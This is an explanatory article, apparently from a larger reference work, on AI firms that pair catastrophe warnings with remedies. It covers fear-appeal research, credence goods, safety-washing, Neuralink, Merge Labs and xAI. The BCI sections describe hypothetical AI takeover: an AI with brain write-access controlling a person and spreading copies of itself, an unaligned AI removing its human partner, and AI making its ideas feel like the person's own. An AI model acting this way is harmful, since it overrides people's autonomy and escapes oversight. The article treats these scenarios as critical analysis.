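# Companies that warn of AI catastrophe and sell a remedy

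## How a warning about AI becomes a reason to buy

Some companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) or sell products around it also warn that the technology could do grave harm, even to humanity as a whole. Several of them offer their own products as protection, such as a brain implant, a humanoid robot, or a chatbot that its maker calls more truthful than its rivals. Buyers, investors and regulators have to judge a warning and a remedy from the same seller, who usually knows more about both than they do and earns money if they accept both.

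On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because the model's capabilities had increased so much. According to Kherroubi Garcia in *Tech Futures* (2026), a critical column on the AI industry, Anthropic warned that public access to the model could lead to serious cybersecurity threats, and formed a consortium, Project Glasswing, to prepare the security industry. The arrangement drew the accusation that Anthropic was selling bomb shelters.

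The announcement made two claims that need to be examined separately. The first was a danger claim, which is a seller's statement that AI will or may cause a particular harm, in this case attacks on computer systems. The second was a cure claim, which is the seller's statement that its own product reduces that harm. Here, the seller said the consortium will get defenders ready.

Four questions apply to any such pair:

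1. Is the danger real?
2. Does the product act on its cause?
3. Does it work at the needed scale?
4. Is the world safer on net, counting the risk the seller adds?

A firm that warns of lead in tap water and sells a filter may be right about the lead, but its filter may remove only chlorine. If the filter does remove lead, one cartridge may serve one tap for a month in a town with forty thousand taps. Even if the filters work everywhere, the firm's own factory may be putting the lead in the river. Strong proof that the water contains lead would not rule out any of these problems.

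### Why the pairing persuades

In communication research, a fear appeal is a message that describes a threat and recommends an action to avert it. Kim Witte set out the extended parallel process model, an influential theory of how people respond to fear appeals, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). She explained it for risk managers in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

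In Witte's account, people first judge how bad a harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial or unlikely, they stop there and do nothing. In 1988, US health and environment officials urged 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were simple and inexpensive, but the public hardly responded because people thought their own radon levels were lower than average.

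People who do feel threatened then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Deliberately or not, they weigh this efficacy against the threat. If the remedy seems equal to the threat, they try to control the danger, like the person in Witte's example who learns about skin cancer, believes that sunscreen prevents it and resolves to wear some at the beach. If the threat seems greater than anything they can do about it, they control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. Efficacy therefore determines whether people act or look away, while the threat determines how strongly they respond. Witte calls the point at which threat begins to outweigh efficacy the critical point. When people have moderate faith in a remedy, a more frightening message pushes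 them toward action up to that point and away from it afterwards.

On this theory, a company that raises alarm about AI will lose much of its audience unless it also offers a credible remedy. Witte suggests that the hazards people dread most and understand least, such as nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste, combine high perceived threat with low perceived efficacy. Catastrophic AI plausibly belongs in the same group. People who feel that way want something to do. After Chernobyl, pollsters asked people living near two French nuclear power stations what they wanted to know. Witte reports that 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to hear about measures to protect the public if one happened. A seller can meet that demand quickly, whether or not the product works, because the theory concerns *perceived* efficacy.

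*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles containing 248 independent samples and 27,372 people. It compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder message or none, and combined the results for attitudes, intentions and behavior. The average difference was 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35). If responses follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the fear appeal ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61 percent of the comparison group. This shift is modest for an individual, but it matters to a seller who reaches millions of people.

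Messages that assured people that the recommended action works, or that they could perform it, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without such assurance. Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended something people do once, such as getting a vaccination (0.43), than something they must keep doing, such as exercising (0.21). A purchase is usually something people do once. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, high-fear messages did no better than moderate-fear ones.

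Some of this evidence counts against Witte. If people who see no remedy retreat into denial, fear appeals without any assurance should backfire, but on average they were only weaker. The figures of 0.43 and 0.21 also come from different studies, which differed in other ways too, so the assurance may not account for the whole gap. The results also varied a great deal from sample to sample.

The larger doubt is whether fear appeals change behavior as well as stated intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found favorable effects on attitudes and intentions, but in the only study that measured behavior, the fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) recounts a decades-long argument among researchers over whether fear appeals work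 at all. Most of the evidence also comes from health, which accounts for 202 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled. The study closest to AI is *When information security depends on font size*, an experiment in which a prominent warning about a high threat produced more fear and a stronger intention to take precautions than a faint warning about a low one, though the effects were small. It is reasonable to expect that a frightening account of AI helps to sell a product against it, but the evidence doesn't support a precise estimate of how much.

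### Why the buyer cannot check

If buyers could easily find out whether they needed a product and whether it had worked, a persuasive but false warning would not earn money for long. Economists sort goods by how buyers learn about them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives the examples of clothes, which people can judge by inspecting them before buying, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it afterwards. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added another class, credence goods. Even after buying one, people cannot judge whether they needed it or how good it is. Car repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples.

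A customer whose car runs again knows that the repair was sufficient but not whether it was necessary, as Chiu and Karni explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (2020). *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of new brake shoes, which work equally well whether or not the old ones needed replacing. This becomes a problem when one expert both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three ways for that expert to cheat: doing too little (undertreatment), doing more than the problem requires (overtreatment), and charging for an expensive job after doing a cheap one (overcharging). They cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than physicians and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. Physicians can check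 a colleague's diagnosis, which probably explains at least part of the gap.

A hypothetical market shows what the seller stands to gain. Suppose 100 people might buy a cure. Ten of them will lose 1,000 each without it and the other ninety face no danger, but only the seller can tell who is at risk. The cure works, costs the seller 50 to make and sells for 200, so each sale brings a profit of 150.

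| | Seller warns only the 10 at risk | Seller warns all 100, and all buy |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's profit | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Gain to the 10 at risk (1,000 saved, 200 paid) | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Loss to the 90 not at risk | 0 | 18,000 |
| Buyers' total | +8,000 | −10,000 |

The seller earns ten times as much by warning everybody as by warning only the ten at risk. Afterwards, all hundred buyers see that they bought the cure and didn't lose 1,000, including the ninety who were never at risk. Those ninety may well recommend it to friends. If the cure did nothing, they would still see the same result, and the seller could truthfully advertise that 90 percent of customers came to no harm.

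A warning by itself doesn't help a buyer much. Before any warning, each person has a 10 percent chance of being at risk, so the expected loss is 100 and the cure is not worth its price of 200. It is worth buying only if that chance is above 20 percent. After a warning, the chance is still 10 percent if the seller is dishonest and warns everybody, but 100 percent if the seller is honest and warns only those at risk. A buyer who beforehand thinks both kinds of seller are equally likely should put her own risk at about 18 percent after a warning, and not buy. She should buy if she beforehand thinks the seller is more than about 56 percent likely to be honest. A reputation for candor about danger is therefore worth money to both honest and dishonest sellers.

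Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that sellers have reason to set prices that remove the gain from cheating when three conditions hold: customers are alike; getting the diagnosis and the treatment from different experts is so costly that customers stay with the one they visited; and customers can either verify which treatment they received or have legal protection against getting too little. Chiu and Karni model customers with different search costs and two suppliers with queues of different lengths, and find no equilibrium free of fraud. The results differ because the papers make different assumptions, and the practical lesson of both is that sellers' honesty depends on the details of the market.

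A remedy for an AI catastrophe is harder to judge than a car repair, because the catastrophe has not happened. A motorist can see that the car still does not start, and in the invented market a useless cure would show up as ten people losing 1,000 each. Nobody can count such failures for a product meant to protect people from superintelligent AI. Every customer is like the ninety in that market, who suffer no harm whether or not the product works. If the catastrophe did come, it might strike all customers at once, and a warranty from the seller would be worth little. A buyer therefore has to consider whether the product has a plausible mechanism, how it performs in tests or against smaller harms of the same kind, and what people with no stake in the sale find when they examine it. Medicine offers a precedent for separating the expert who gives advice from the seller. Dulleck and Kerschbamer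 point out that separating doctors from pharmacies removes the doctor's profit from prescribing more drugs. By contrast, a company that trains a frontier AI model is often both the best-informed judge of the model's dangers and its seller.

### Two precedents

In medicine, widening a danger to fit a product is called disease mongering, a term Lynn Payer popularized in the 1990s. *The Fight against Disease Mongering* (Moynihan and Henry, 2006) defines it as selling sickness by stretching the boundaries of illness to enlarge the market for treatment. Drug companies, public relations firms, doctors and patient groups present a condition as widespread, severe and treatable with pills, a combination that closely resembles an effective fear appeal.

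In 2003 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline began a campaign to raise awareness of restless legs syndrome, an urge to move the legs that can ruin a night's sleep. Two years later the US Food and Drug Administration approved the company's drug ropinirole to treat it. *Giving Legs to Restless Legs* (Woloshin and Schwartz, 2006) analyzed 33 newspaper articles about the syndrome from that period. Almost two thirds estimated how common it was, often at 1 in 10 adults, and no article questioned the estimate. That figure came from a study that asked a single question instead of checking the four standard diagnostic criteria. In a larger study, 7 percent of respondents met all four criteria, and 2.7 percent had symptoms distressing and frequent enough that drug treatment might be appropriate, though Woloshin and Schwartz think even 2.7 percent is too high.

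In a 12-week trial of the drug, ropinirole, 73 percent of patients taking it improved by the required margin, compared with 57 percent on a placebo, but 40 percent had nausea, compared with 8 percent on the placebo. Only one of the articles gave a figure for the benefit. The danger was real for some people, and the drug helped a minority of them. The campaign's main fault was that it addressed so many people who were healthy or only mildly affected.

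Companies market whole-body magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans directly to healthy people. *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* (2026) reports that such screening finds cancer in 1 to 2 percent of people without symptoms and incidental findings in up to 97 percent. Guniganti and Kierans (2026), in *Reply to Letter to the Editor*, object that only 10 to 25 percent of these findings are clinically significant or need follow-up, and that careful explanation prevents most of the distress. The public rarely hears about this dispute. *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis* (2025) found that of 982 posts about medical tests prone to overuse, 87.1 percent mentioned benefits and 6.1 percent mentioned overdiagnosis.

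The phrase "fear, uncertainty and doubt," or FUD, comes from the computer industry and is also a common complaint about the marketing of security software. Kherroubi Garcia traces it to Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer who founded a rival firm in the 1970s and accused IBM's sales staff of frightening his potential customers. In 1996 the owners of DR-DOS, a competitor to Microsoft's operating system, accused Microsoft of the same tactic, among others, and Microsoft later settled for an estimated $275 million. In both disputes the alarm was about a competitor's product. Kherroubi Garcia argues that AI companies now stress the danger of their *own* products, to appear to be the only people fit to build and even regulate them. If he is right, the companies gain trust, which the invented market shows to be valuable. But the comparison with IBM does not account for the risks they take. An old-fashioned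 FUD campaign poses little risk to the company that runs it, whereas a company that calls its own model dangerous may also invite regulation and lawsuits and make customers nervous.

### Safety-washing, AI washing and criti-hype

Safety-washing means misleading people into thinking that a product, a piece of research or a company is safer, or more concerned with safety, than it really is. The word is modelled on greenwashing, the same practice with environmental claims. It spread through *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk. The post opens with the oil company Chevron, which cheaply maintains a two-acre butterfly preserve and has spent many millions on advertisements featuring it. It then describes a start-up that called training AI to use every software interface in the world the "safest path to general intelligence." The author proposed the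 word because people notice a practice more easily once it has a name. A commenter replied that colleagues in AI ethics had already used it often in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack, as far as anyone could recall, which would explain why the author's search had found so little.

Vaintrob discussed the idea more fully in *Beware safety-washing* (January 2023). According to Vaintrob, a company can pick whichever notion of safety is convenient, use the word for other virtues such as politeness or lack of bias, or show off a safety team that has little power. One of the harms Vaintrob names is that a company that wins public approval with the label alone has less reason to spend money on safety itself. Both posts acknowledge that the practice can do some good, much as a hotel that asks guests to reuse towels to cut its laundry bill still saves some water. A company can therefore be accused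 of safety-washing even if its work has a small real benefit, and the dispute is over how far its claims exceed that benefit. A later study of benchmarks applied the term to safety tests that mostly measure a model's general ability.

AI washing means exaggerating how much AI a product contains or what that AI can do. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined a different term, criti-hype, for criticism or alarm that assumes a technology is as powerful as advertised and so helps to advertise it. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* cites an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who says Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitches investors a "mind-control ray," an overblown power to make people buy things. A critic who attacks Meta for controlling minds reinforces the pitch. Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech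 Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to talk of AI doom.

Suppose a firm sells software to detect cloned voices on the telephone. If the software is just a list of blocked numbers but the firm markets it as machine learning, the firm is AI washing. If the software does use machine learning but misses the clones that criminals use, and the firm advertises protection anyway, the firm is safety-washing, in this case by exaggerating the remedy. A columnist who has seen only the cloning industry's own demonstrations and writes that no one can trust a phone call again is exaggerating the danger. This is criti-hype, even if the columnist is sincere and earns nothing from it.

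None of these words proves a warning false. Kherroubi Garcia concludes that the public should see the industry's alarms only as an attempt to manufacture trust, yet one of his examples is the 2023 call for a pause in training the most powerful models, which came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with no model to sell. In the invented market, the seller who warns everybody is still right about ten people. A buyer who gives that seller's warning no weight should return to her original estimate of 10 percent. If she drops to zero because the seller is greedy, she makes a new mistake, and a serious one if she is among the ten.

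Critics of disease mongering met the same objection. In *Confessions of a Disease Monger*, Phelps (2006), a doctor whom drug companies paid to teach colleagues to recognize bipolar disorder, answered that hundreds of people had thanked him for explaining their symptoms, and that his critics had books to sell too. The thanks are weak evidence for the same reason that the ninety satisfied customers are, but his point about his critics' interests is fair. Even Moynihan and Henry grant that industry-funded campaigns about preventing and treating HIV/AIDS were valuable.

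## Brain implants as protection against superintelligent AI: Neuralink and Merge Labs

A brain–computer interface (BCI) is a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, founded Neuralink in 2016 to build one. Surgeons have implanted its device in people with paralysis, who use it to control a computer with their thoughts. Musk has long given another reason for the company to exist, which is his belief that such implants could help protect humanity from AI far more intelligent than people. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a similar argument in 2017 and has since co-founded a BCI company, Merge Labs.

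### Musk's argument

In April 2017 Musk tweeted that the aspiration for Neuralink was "to avoid AI becoming other," as Fortune reported. In a 2018 television interview, he compared humanity's future to that of gorillas and chimpanzees, which survive in small pockets of land because humans, who are smarter, took the rest (Axios, *Elon Musk*). He wanted a "symbiosis" with AI to keep governments and large corporations from monopolizing intelligence. At a July 2019 presentation, he said Neuralink would cure diseases and ultimately "secure humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI" (Axios, *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI*). He explained his reasoning more fully on Lex Fridman's podcast in August 2024 (*Transcript for Elon Musk*).

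Put together, these statements make an argument with five premises:

1. AI will become far more intelligent than people.
2. An AI like that could push humanity aside if it loses touch with what people want.
3. People still have something to offer it, because human minds are a source of will or purpose.
4. Speech and typing are too slow to keep the AI in touch with that will.
5. An implant with enough electrodes would let people communicate thousands or even millions of times faster.

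Musk concludes that implants would better align AI with "collective human will." He told Fridman that the idea may help with AI safety but is not a complete or certain solution. He made a stronger claim in 2019, when Axios reported that he regarded BCIs as the best defense against AI leaving humanity behind.

In 2019 many AI researchers rejected the first premise because computers still struggled with basic tasks, but that objection is less convincing now. The gorilla comparison gives weaker support to the second premise. Gorillas lost their forests to a species that wanted the land, so the comparison holds only if AI comes to want something that people need. Many people who study AI risk consider that plausible, and a reader can grant it for the sake of argument because the case for the implant depends mostly on the other three premises.

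Whether an implant would protect people also depends on what "merging" with AI means. In the gorilla comparison, people merge with AI to stay competitive with it. In the 2024 interview, they merge to tell AI what they want. The 2017 tweet suggests that people and AI would become one system, leaving no "other" to fear. An implant could achieve one of these aims without achieving the others.

### How much a faster link could carry

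*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews most of a century of measurements of how fast people take in information and act on it, in bits per second. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second. Small differences in how hard she strikes the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

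The typist might be slow only because her fingers are. To separate thinking from moving, Zheng and Meister considered competitors who memorize a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 2^65 possible positions, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. A recent record holder spent about 5.5 seconds looking at the cube, or roughly 12 bits a second, and about 7 seconds solving it. Looking took almost half the total time, which suggests that the hands weren't the main bottleneck.

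Rates for other tasks ranged from about 5 bits a second for memorizing strings of ones and zeros to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects, with speech at 39. "Ten bits" is therefore a rough figure, and critics can fairly say that it is too low for some activities. But Musk told Fridman that Neuralink might reach a megabit (a million bits) a second in five years, and a person who produced 50 bits a second would use only 1/20,000 of that capacity.

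Zheng and Meister call the opposing belief "the Musk illusion." People could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as though their minds hold all of them at once, but they can do only one at a time. The two neuroscientists predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would serve him just as well. Suppose a woman spends nine minutes deciding what she wants an AI to do and one minute typing the request. Even an instantaneous link would save her only the minute of typing.

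Musk has a partial answer. He told Fridman that words are compressed versions of richer concepts, and that much of the brain's work goes into the compression. A link that carried the concepts uncompressed would spare people that work. But he conceded that compression may be useful, because it forces people to work out what matters, and that faster communication would probably make them more verbose.

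Jiang (2026) points out a gap in the estimate in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. All these measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside. However, Jiang doubts that a higher-bandwidth link would give access to it, and distinguishes among the signals an implant records, the information a computer can decode from them, and the part of that information the person endorses. A word can be active in the brain while it is only one of several candidates, and a person can prepare an action and then cancel it. Better recording picks up more of these half-formed states, but the person still has to choose among them at her own pace.

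The difference between a brain signal and a decision matters for AI safety. Musk attributes much of human will to the limbic system, which he associates with appetites such as sex and food, and he suggested that a benign AI might simply try to make it happy. If a dieter craved cake every time he passed a bakery, an AI that acted on the craving would respond quickly but ignore his decision to diet.

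Paradromics, which develops high-data-rate implants and so has a stake in the dispute, has replied to Zheng and Meister. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle, its chief executive, puts perception and behavior at less than 50 bits a second, close to their figures. In *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, the company bases its case on how much neural data a computer needs to work out accurately what someone is trying to say or do. A computer may well need a large amount of noisy data to recover a few bits reliably, and Jiang agrees that more electrodes can reduce errors. That is a good reason to give a paralyzed patient more of them. But Musk's fifth premise requires people to express far more than they do now, and better decoding does not make them do so.

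### Staying competitive

Even if Musk is right about the implant, his own figures imply that people would still communicate far more slowly than AI. He said that AI might communicate at trillions of bits a second, and that implants might raise human output by a factor of a thousand to a million, perhaps more. A millionfold increase would take a person from 10 bits a second to 10 million, and an AI communicating at one trillion bits a second would still be 100,000 times faster.

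Communicating faster also does not make someone more intelligent. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, Shulman (2023) argues that the bottleneck is the speed of human thought. He expects the available enhancements to let people keep up with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, for a few weeks or months at most. AI would keep improving while brains stayed much the same, so the human in a human–AI pair would soon contribute almost nothing, like a chess player who only relays a computer's moves.

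The pseudonymous writer niplav argues in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that if an implant makes people twice as good at overseeing AI, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. Researchers working to make AI more powerful could also buy implants, so the technology might speed up the development of dangerous AI as much as the work of defending against it.

The implants may also arrive too late. In 2019 Musk hoped to put Neuralink's device into a person the following year, but the first operation took place in January 2024. Later that year he guessed that people might become "some sort of futuristic cyborg" in 10 or 15 years. Participants in a workshop on brain technology and AI safety thought the hardware might arrive after AGI and identified this as a major risk for the whole approach, according to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January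 2023*.

Shulman does see some value in enhancing people before AGI arrives, because smarter people might make better early decisions, including about how to align the first AGI systems. But he thinks it would be hard to get large gains from a BCI, because much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development, which is over by adulthood.

### Telling AI what people want

Musk used a houseplant to explain the communication problem to Fridman. Someone might want to make the plant happy but struggle because it "is not saying a lot." The example assumes that this person already wants the plant to be happy, whereas someone who wanted the windowsill for something else would throw the plant out even if it could object.

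A contributor to the forum discussion *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* argues that alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, is hard because it is difficult to aim an AI's thinking at any chosen goal, not because AI would struggle to understand human values. A bicycle thief understands that the owner wants to keep the bicycle but steals it anyway. If that is the main difficulty, conveying human wishes to an AI faster would improve its knowledge of them without giving it any more reason to act on them.

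Shulman argues, against Musk, that letting an advanced AI read and write to human brains would be dangerous unless people could trust it. But an AI that deserved this trust and wanted to help would understand people very well through ordinary speech, so the link would be mostly unnecessary.

Writing to the brain is more dangerous than reading from it. As niplav observes, people have long evolved to resist manipulation by other people's words, but evolution hasn't prepared the brain for an attack on its neurons. An AI with write access might take control of a person and use her to spread copies of itself. A read-only device would prevent that attack, though the AI would still learn more about human psychology from it. Neuralink's implants for computer control read brain signals, but its planned vision implant has to stimulate neurons to make people see, and Musk describes the technology as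 "a generalized input-output device."

The dilemma is less severe for an AI that people partly trust or are still training. Such a system might benefit from information about people that speech doesn't convey, and the better arguments for BCIs as a safety tool start from that possibility.

### Becoming one system

Tim Urban, author of the blog Wait But Why, defended the third kind of merging in a 2017 post about Neuralink, which niplav quotes. Urban observed that people say "I'm hungry," never "my limbic system is hungry." Musk expects an implanted AI to feel as much a part of a person as her limbic system does. When the AI solved a problem, she would think she had solved it herself, and when she disagreed with it, the argument would feel like ordinary indecision.

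niplav objects that the limbic system is a poor model for this. It is not a more intelligent agent than the rest of the brain with goals of its own, which is what an unaligned superintelligent AI would be. An AI of that kind would also have a motive to remove the human part of the pair, because she could interfere with its plans. Merging would therefore be safe only if the AI were already aligned, or at least not bent on maximizing some goal.

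The feeling of unity that Urban describes is also weak evidence that the person and the AI share goals, because it fits a takeover as well as it fits a merger. An AI that could write to someone's brain might be able to make its own ideas feel like hers, and she would then be unable to notice a disagreement.

### BCIs as a source of data

In 2021, Robert Long set out a more modest proposal to use BCIs to measure brain activity, without merging people with AI. Developers train AI partly on human answers and approval, but a typed answer reveals only a little of what the person thought and felt. If a volunteer wore a BCI while answering questions for half an hour, the recording might show hesitation, discomfort or enthusiasm that a yes or no leaves out. Developers could then train a model to imitate the volunteer's brain activity along with her words, or reward it according to her full reaction.

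This proposal partly avoids the bicycle-thief objection, because the data would go into training, which can shape a model's goals as well as its knowledge. It also needs no write access. Non-invasive scanners might be enough, although nobody yet knows how detailed the signals would have to be. But researchers would first have to learn which signals indicate approval, probably by asking people, and the result might be no better than a rating from 1 to 10. niplav doubts that the brain stores a person's ultimate values separately from her habits and plans, in a form that an AI could read directly.

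Other proposals concern oversight. In *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, Burns considers whether BCIs could let people supervise advanced AI in real time and intervene faster. niplav suggests that a person with an implant might follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and catch it planning something harmful. Shulman mentions the possibility that American and Chinese leaders could use BCIs to verify each other's honesty about an AGI treaty.

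All these ideas are speculative. After collecting the arguments, niplav raised the estimated value of BCI research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, but still found work on understanding AI systems from the inside more promising, and worried that a company rested on "a vision that has no clearly articulated path to success." Long's proposal, perhaps the most practical, gives little support to Neuralink's larger ambition. A laboratory could test the proposal with a modest number of volunteers, whereas Musk told Fridman he expects hundreds of millions of people to have implants within a couple of decades.

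### What Neuralink has built

On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved LINK, which the company called the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface (BCI). A pivotal trial is a late-stage study meant to provide the main evidence on whether a device is safe and effective. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reports that the trial will involve people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) stresses that the implant remains investigational and that even a successful trial would not automatically allow Neuralink to sell it.

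| | What Musk's argument needs | What Neuralink has |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Enough people to express a "collective human will" | More than 30 participants by November 2026 |
| Speed | Roughly 10,000 to 10 million bits a second | Probably about 8 bits a second (first user, 2024) |
| Purpose | Connecting healthy people to AI | Restoring lost abilities to people with severe disabilities |
| Regulatory status | Permission to operate on healthy people | Permission to run trials |

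Musk told Fridman that the first user had reached twice the world-record speed, which the transcript gives as "a bit per second." That can't be right, because Zheng and Meister calculate that an earlier implant, which decoded imagined handwriting, already reached 1.5 bits a second. He probably said "eight bits." Tests of cursor control count bits differently from tests of typing, so the comparison with a typist's 10 bits a second is only rough.

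A few bits a second can make a great difference to someone who can't move. Neuralink's first user, Noland Arbaugh, was paralyzed below the neck in a 2016 accident. According to Vance's *The Merge*, Arbaugh spent eight years using a computer with a stick held in his mouth, and hoped an implant would let him browse the web, play chess and return to video games. He received it on January 28, 2024. On Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page, Arbaugh says he has found work through the implant, and a photograph shows the second recipient writing on a whiteboard with a robotic arm. Silverman reports that Bradford Smith, the first participant with ALS, can type using only brain signals.

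Neuralink is also running a speech trial and plans another to restore some sight to people with severe vision loss. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the speech implant turned a patient's imagined words into sound, in a version of the patient's voice from before the illness, though peer-reviewed data were still pending. The Drey Dossier, a commentary newsletter, complained in December 2026 that Neuralink had not yet produced a promised peer-reviewed paper on its human trials. Without such papers, outsiders must rely heavily on the company and its users for evidence of how well the device works and how often it fails.

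Some critics think the pursuit of bandwidth has made BCIs more invasive than most patients need. To fit Neuralink's device, a surgeon removes a disc of skull and a robot sews threads of electrodes into the brain. Competitors' devices are less invasive. Synchron places about 16 electrodes inside a blood vessel, and Precision Neuroscience lays a thin sheet of electrodes on the brain's surface. Both capture less detail than threads close to individual neurons can. Zheng and Meister argue that patients need to send and receive only a few bits a second, and that devices requiring no hole in the skull can usually handle that rate. They accept that implants could greatly help people who struggle to speak, but note that most paralyzed people can dictate to a computer instead.

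Arbaugh's experience counts against part of that criticism. He can speak well enough to give Fridman a long interview, yet he still wanted the implant, and dictation is a clumsy way to play a video game. Arbaugh's device also worked with only about 10 to 15 percent of its electrodes providing signals, according to Musk. Neuralink's defenders can take this as proof that it helps to implant spare electrodes, while its critics can say that controlling a cursor evidently takes far fewer electrodes than the company implants.

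Musk told Fridman that no new implant can be perfectly safe, so Neuralink should begin with people who have the most to gain and consider healthy users only after thousands of patients have used the implant for years with minimal risk. This fits what Kenneth Shepard, a BCI researcher at Columbia University, told Axios in 2019: the FDA would want the benefits of an implant to far outweigh its risks, and approval for healthy people was a long shot. But Musk also said that Neuralink would aim to give its patients faster communication than healthy people have. "While we're in there, why not?" he asked. One reason might be that a patient who wants a dependable cursor gains little from extra hardware meant to achieve superhuman speed, but would bear any added surgical risk.

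The medical product is much easier to judge than the protection against AI. A user can see within minutes whether the cursor goes where she wants, though not whether the implant has long-term risks. No user can see whether her implant has made superintelligent AI less dangerous, so that protection is a credence good. Neuralink does not currently sell implants as protection against AI, and its trial recruitment page offers help with paralysis, speech and blindness. Asked in 2019 how the business would support itself, Musk said that treating brain diseases and injuries would easily pay for it.

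The AI argument probably also helps the company attract attention, as well as engineers and investors who might find a medical device less exciting. By the time of the 2024 interview, Musk had a stake in the technology he warned about through his chatbot company, xAI. He told Fridman that winning in AI required more computing power for training than anyone else had. Any safety benefit from Neuralink would have to be weighed against the risk added by the race to build more powerful AI.

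### Merge Labs

Altman's 2017 essay "The Merge" gave a warning much like Musk's. He wrote that superhuman AI would arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first, and that two species that want the same thing will come into conflict when only one can have it. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put people and machines on the same team. He defined the term loosely enough to include both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot.

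On January 15, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was investing in the seed funding round of Merge Labs. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the start-up's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience." Merge hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of wires in the brain tissue. If that works, it would answer much of the criticism about surgery. Merge also promises much higher bandwidth, but Zheng and Meister's objection would still apply because its users would think no faster than anyone else.

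Altman runs OpenAI, the investor, and also co-founded Merge, in what OpenAI calls "a personal capacity." His co-founders are three BCI researchers and two other entrepreneurs, one of whom, Alex Blania, also runs Altman's proof-of-humanity company. Besides the investment, OpenAI and Merge plan to develop AI models for the research together. OpenAI's money and technology could raise the value of any stake Altman holds in Merge, but the announcement does not state how much OpenAI invested, what share it received, or who at OpenAI approved the deal.

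The announcement also leaves out the danger, with no mention of a rival species or a conflict to avert. OpenAI presents BCIs as a "natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI." Altman may have changed his mind since 2017, or OpenAI may prefer not to describe AI as a threat while it sells AI to the public. In its pitch for Merge, OpenAI promises a better way to use AI, without a fear appeal or a cure claim, and future customers will be able to judge that promise by trying the product.

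## A rival chatbot as the safer AI: xAI and Grok

In late March 2023, Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI training. On April 17, he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would launch a competitor to ChatGPT called TruthGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe." He argued that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) describes a Nevada filing according to which he had formed the company, X.AI Corp., on March 9, before the letter came out.

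TruthGPT became Grok, a chatbot with its own app and an account on Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter. SpaceX has since bought xAI, which now also does business as SpaceXAI. When Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, mainly as a tool for programming and office work, Musk still called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Musk also complained to Carlson that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be "politically correct." A blunter chatbot might appeal to customers who never think about human extinction. His pitch promises both less bias and protection for humanity, but Grok could be less biased without protecting humanity.

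### Would a curious AI protect people?

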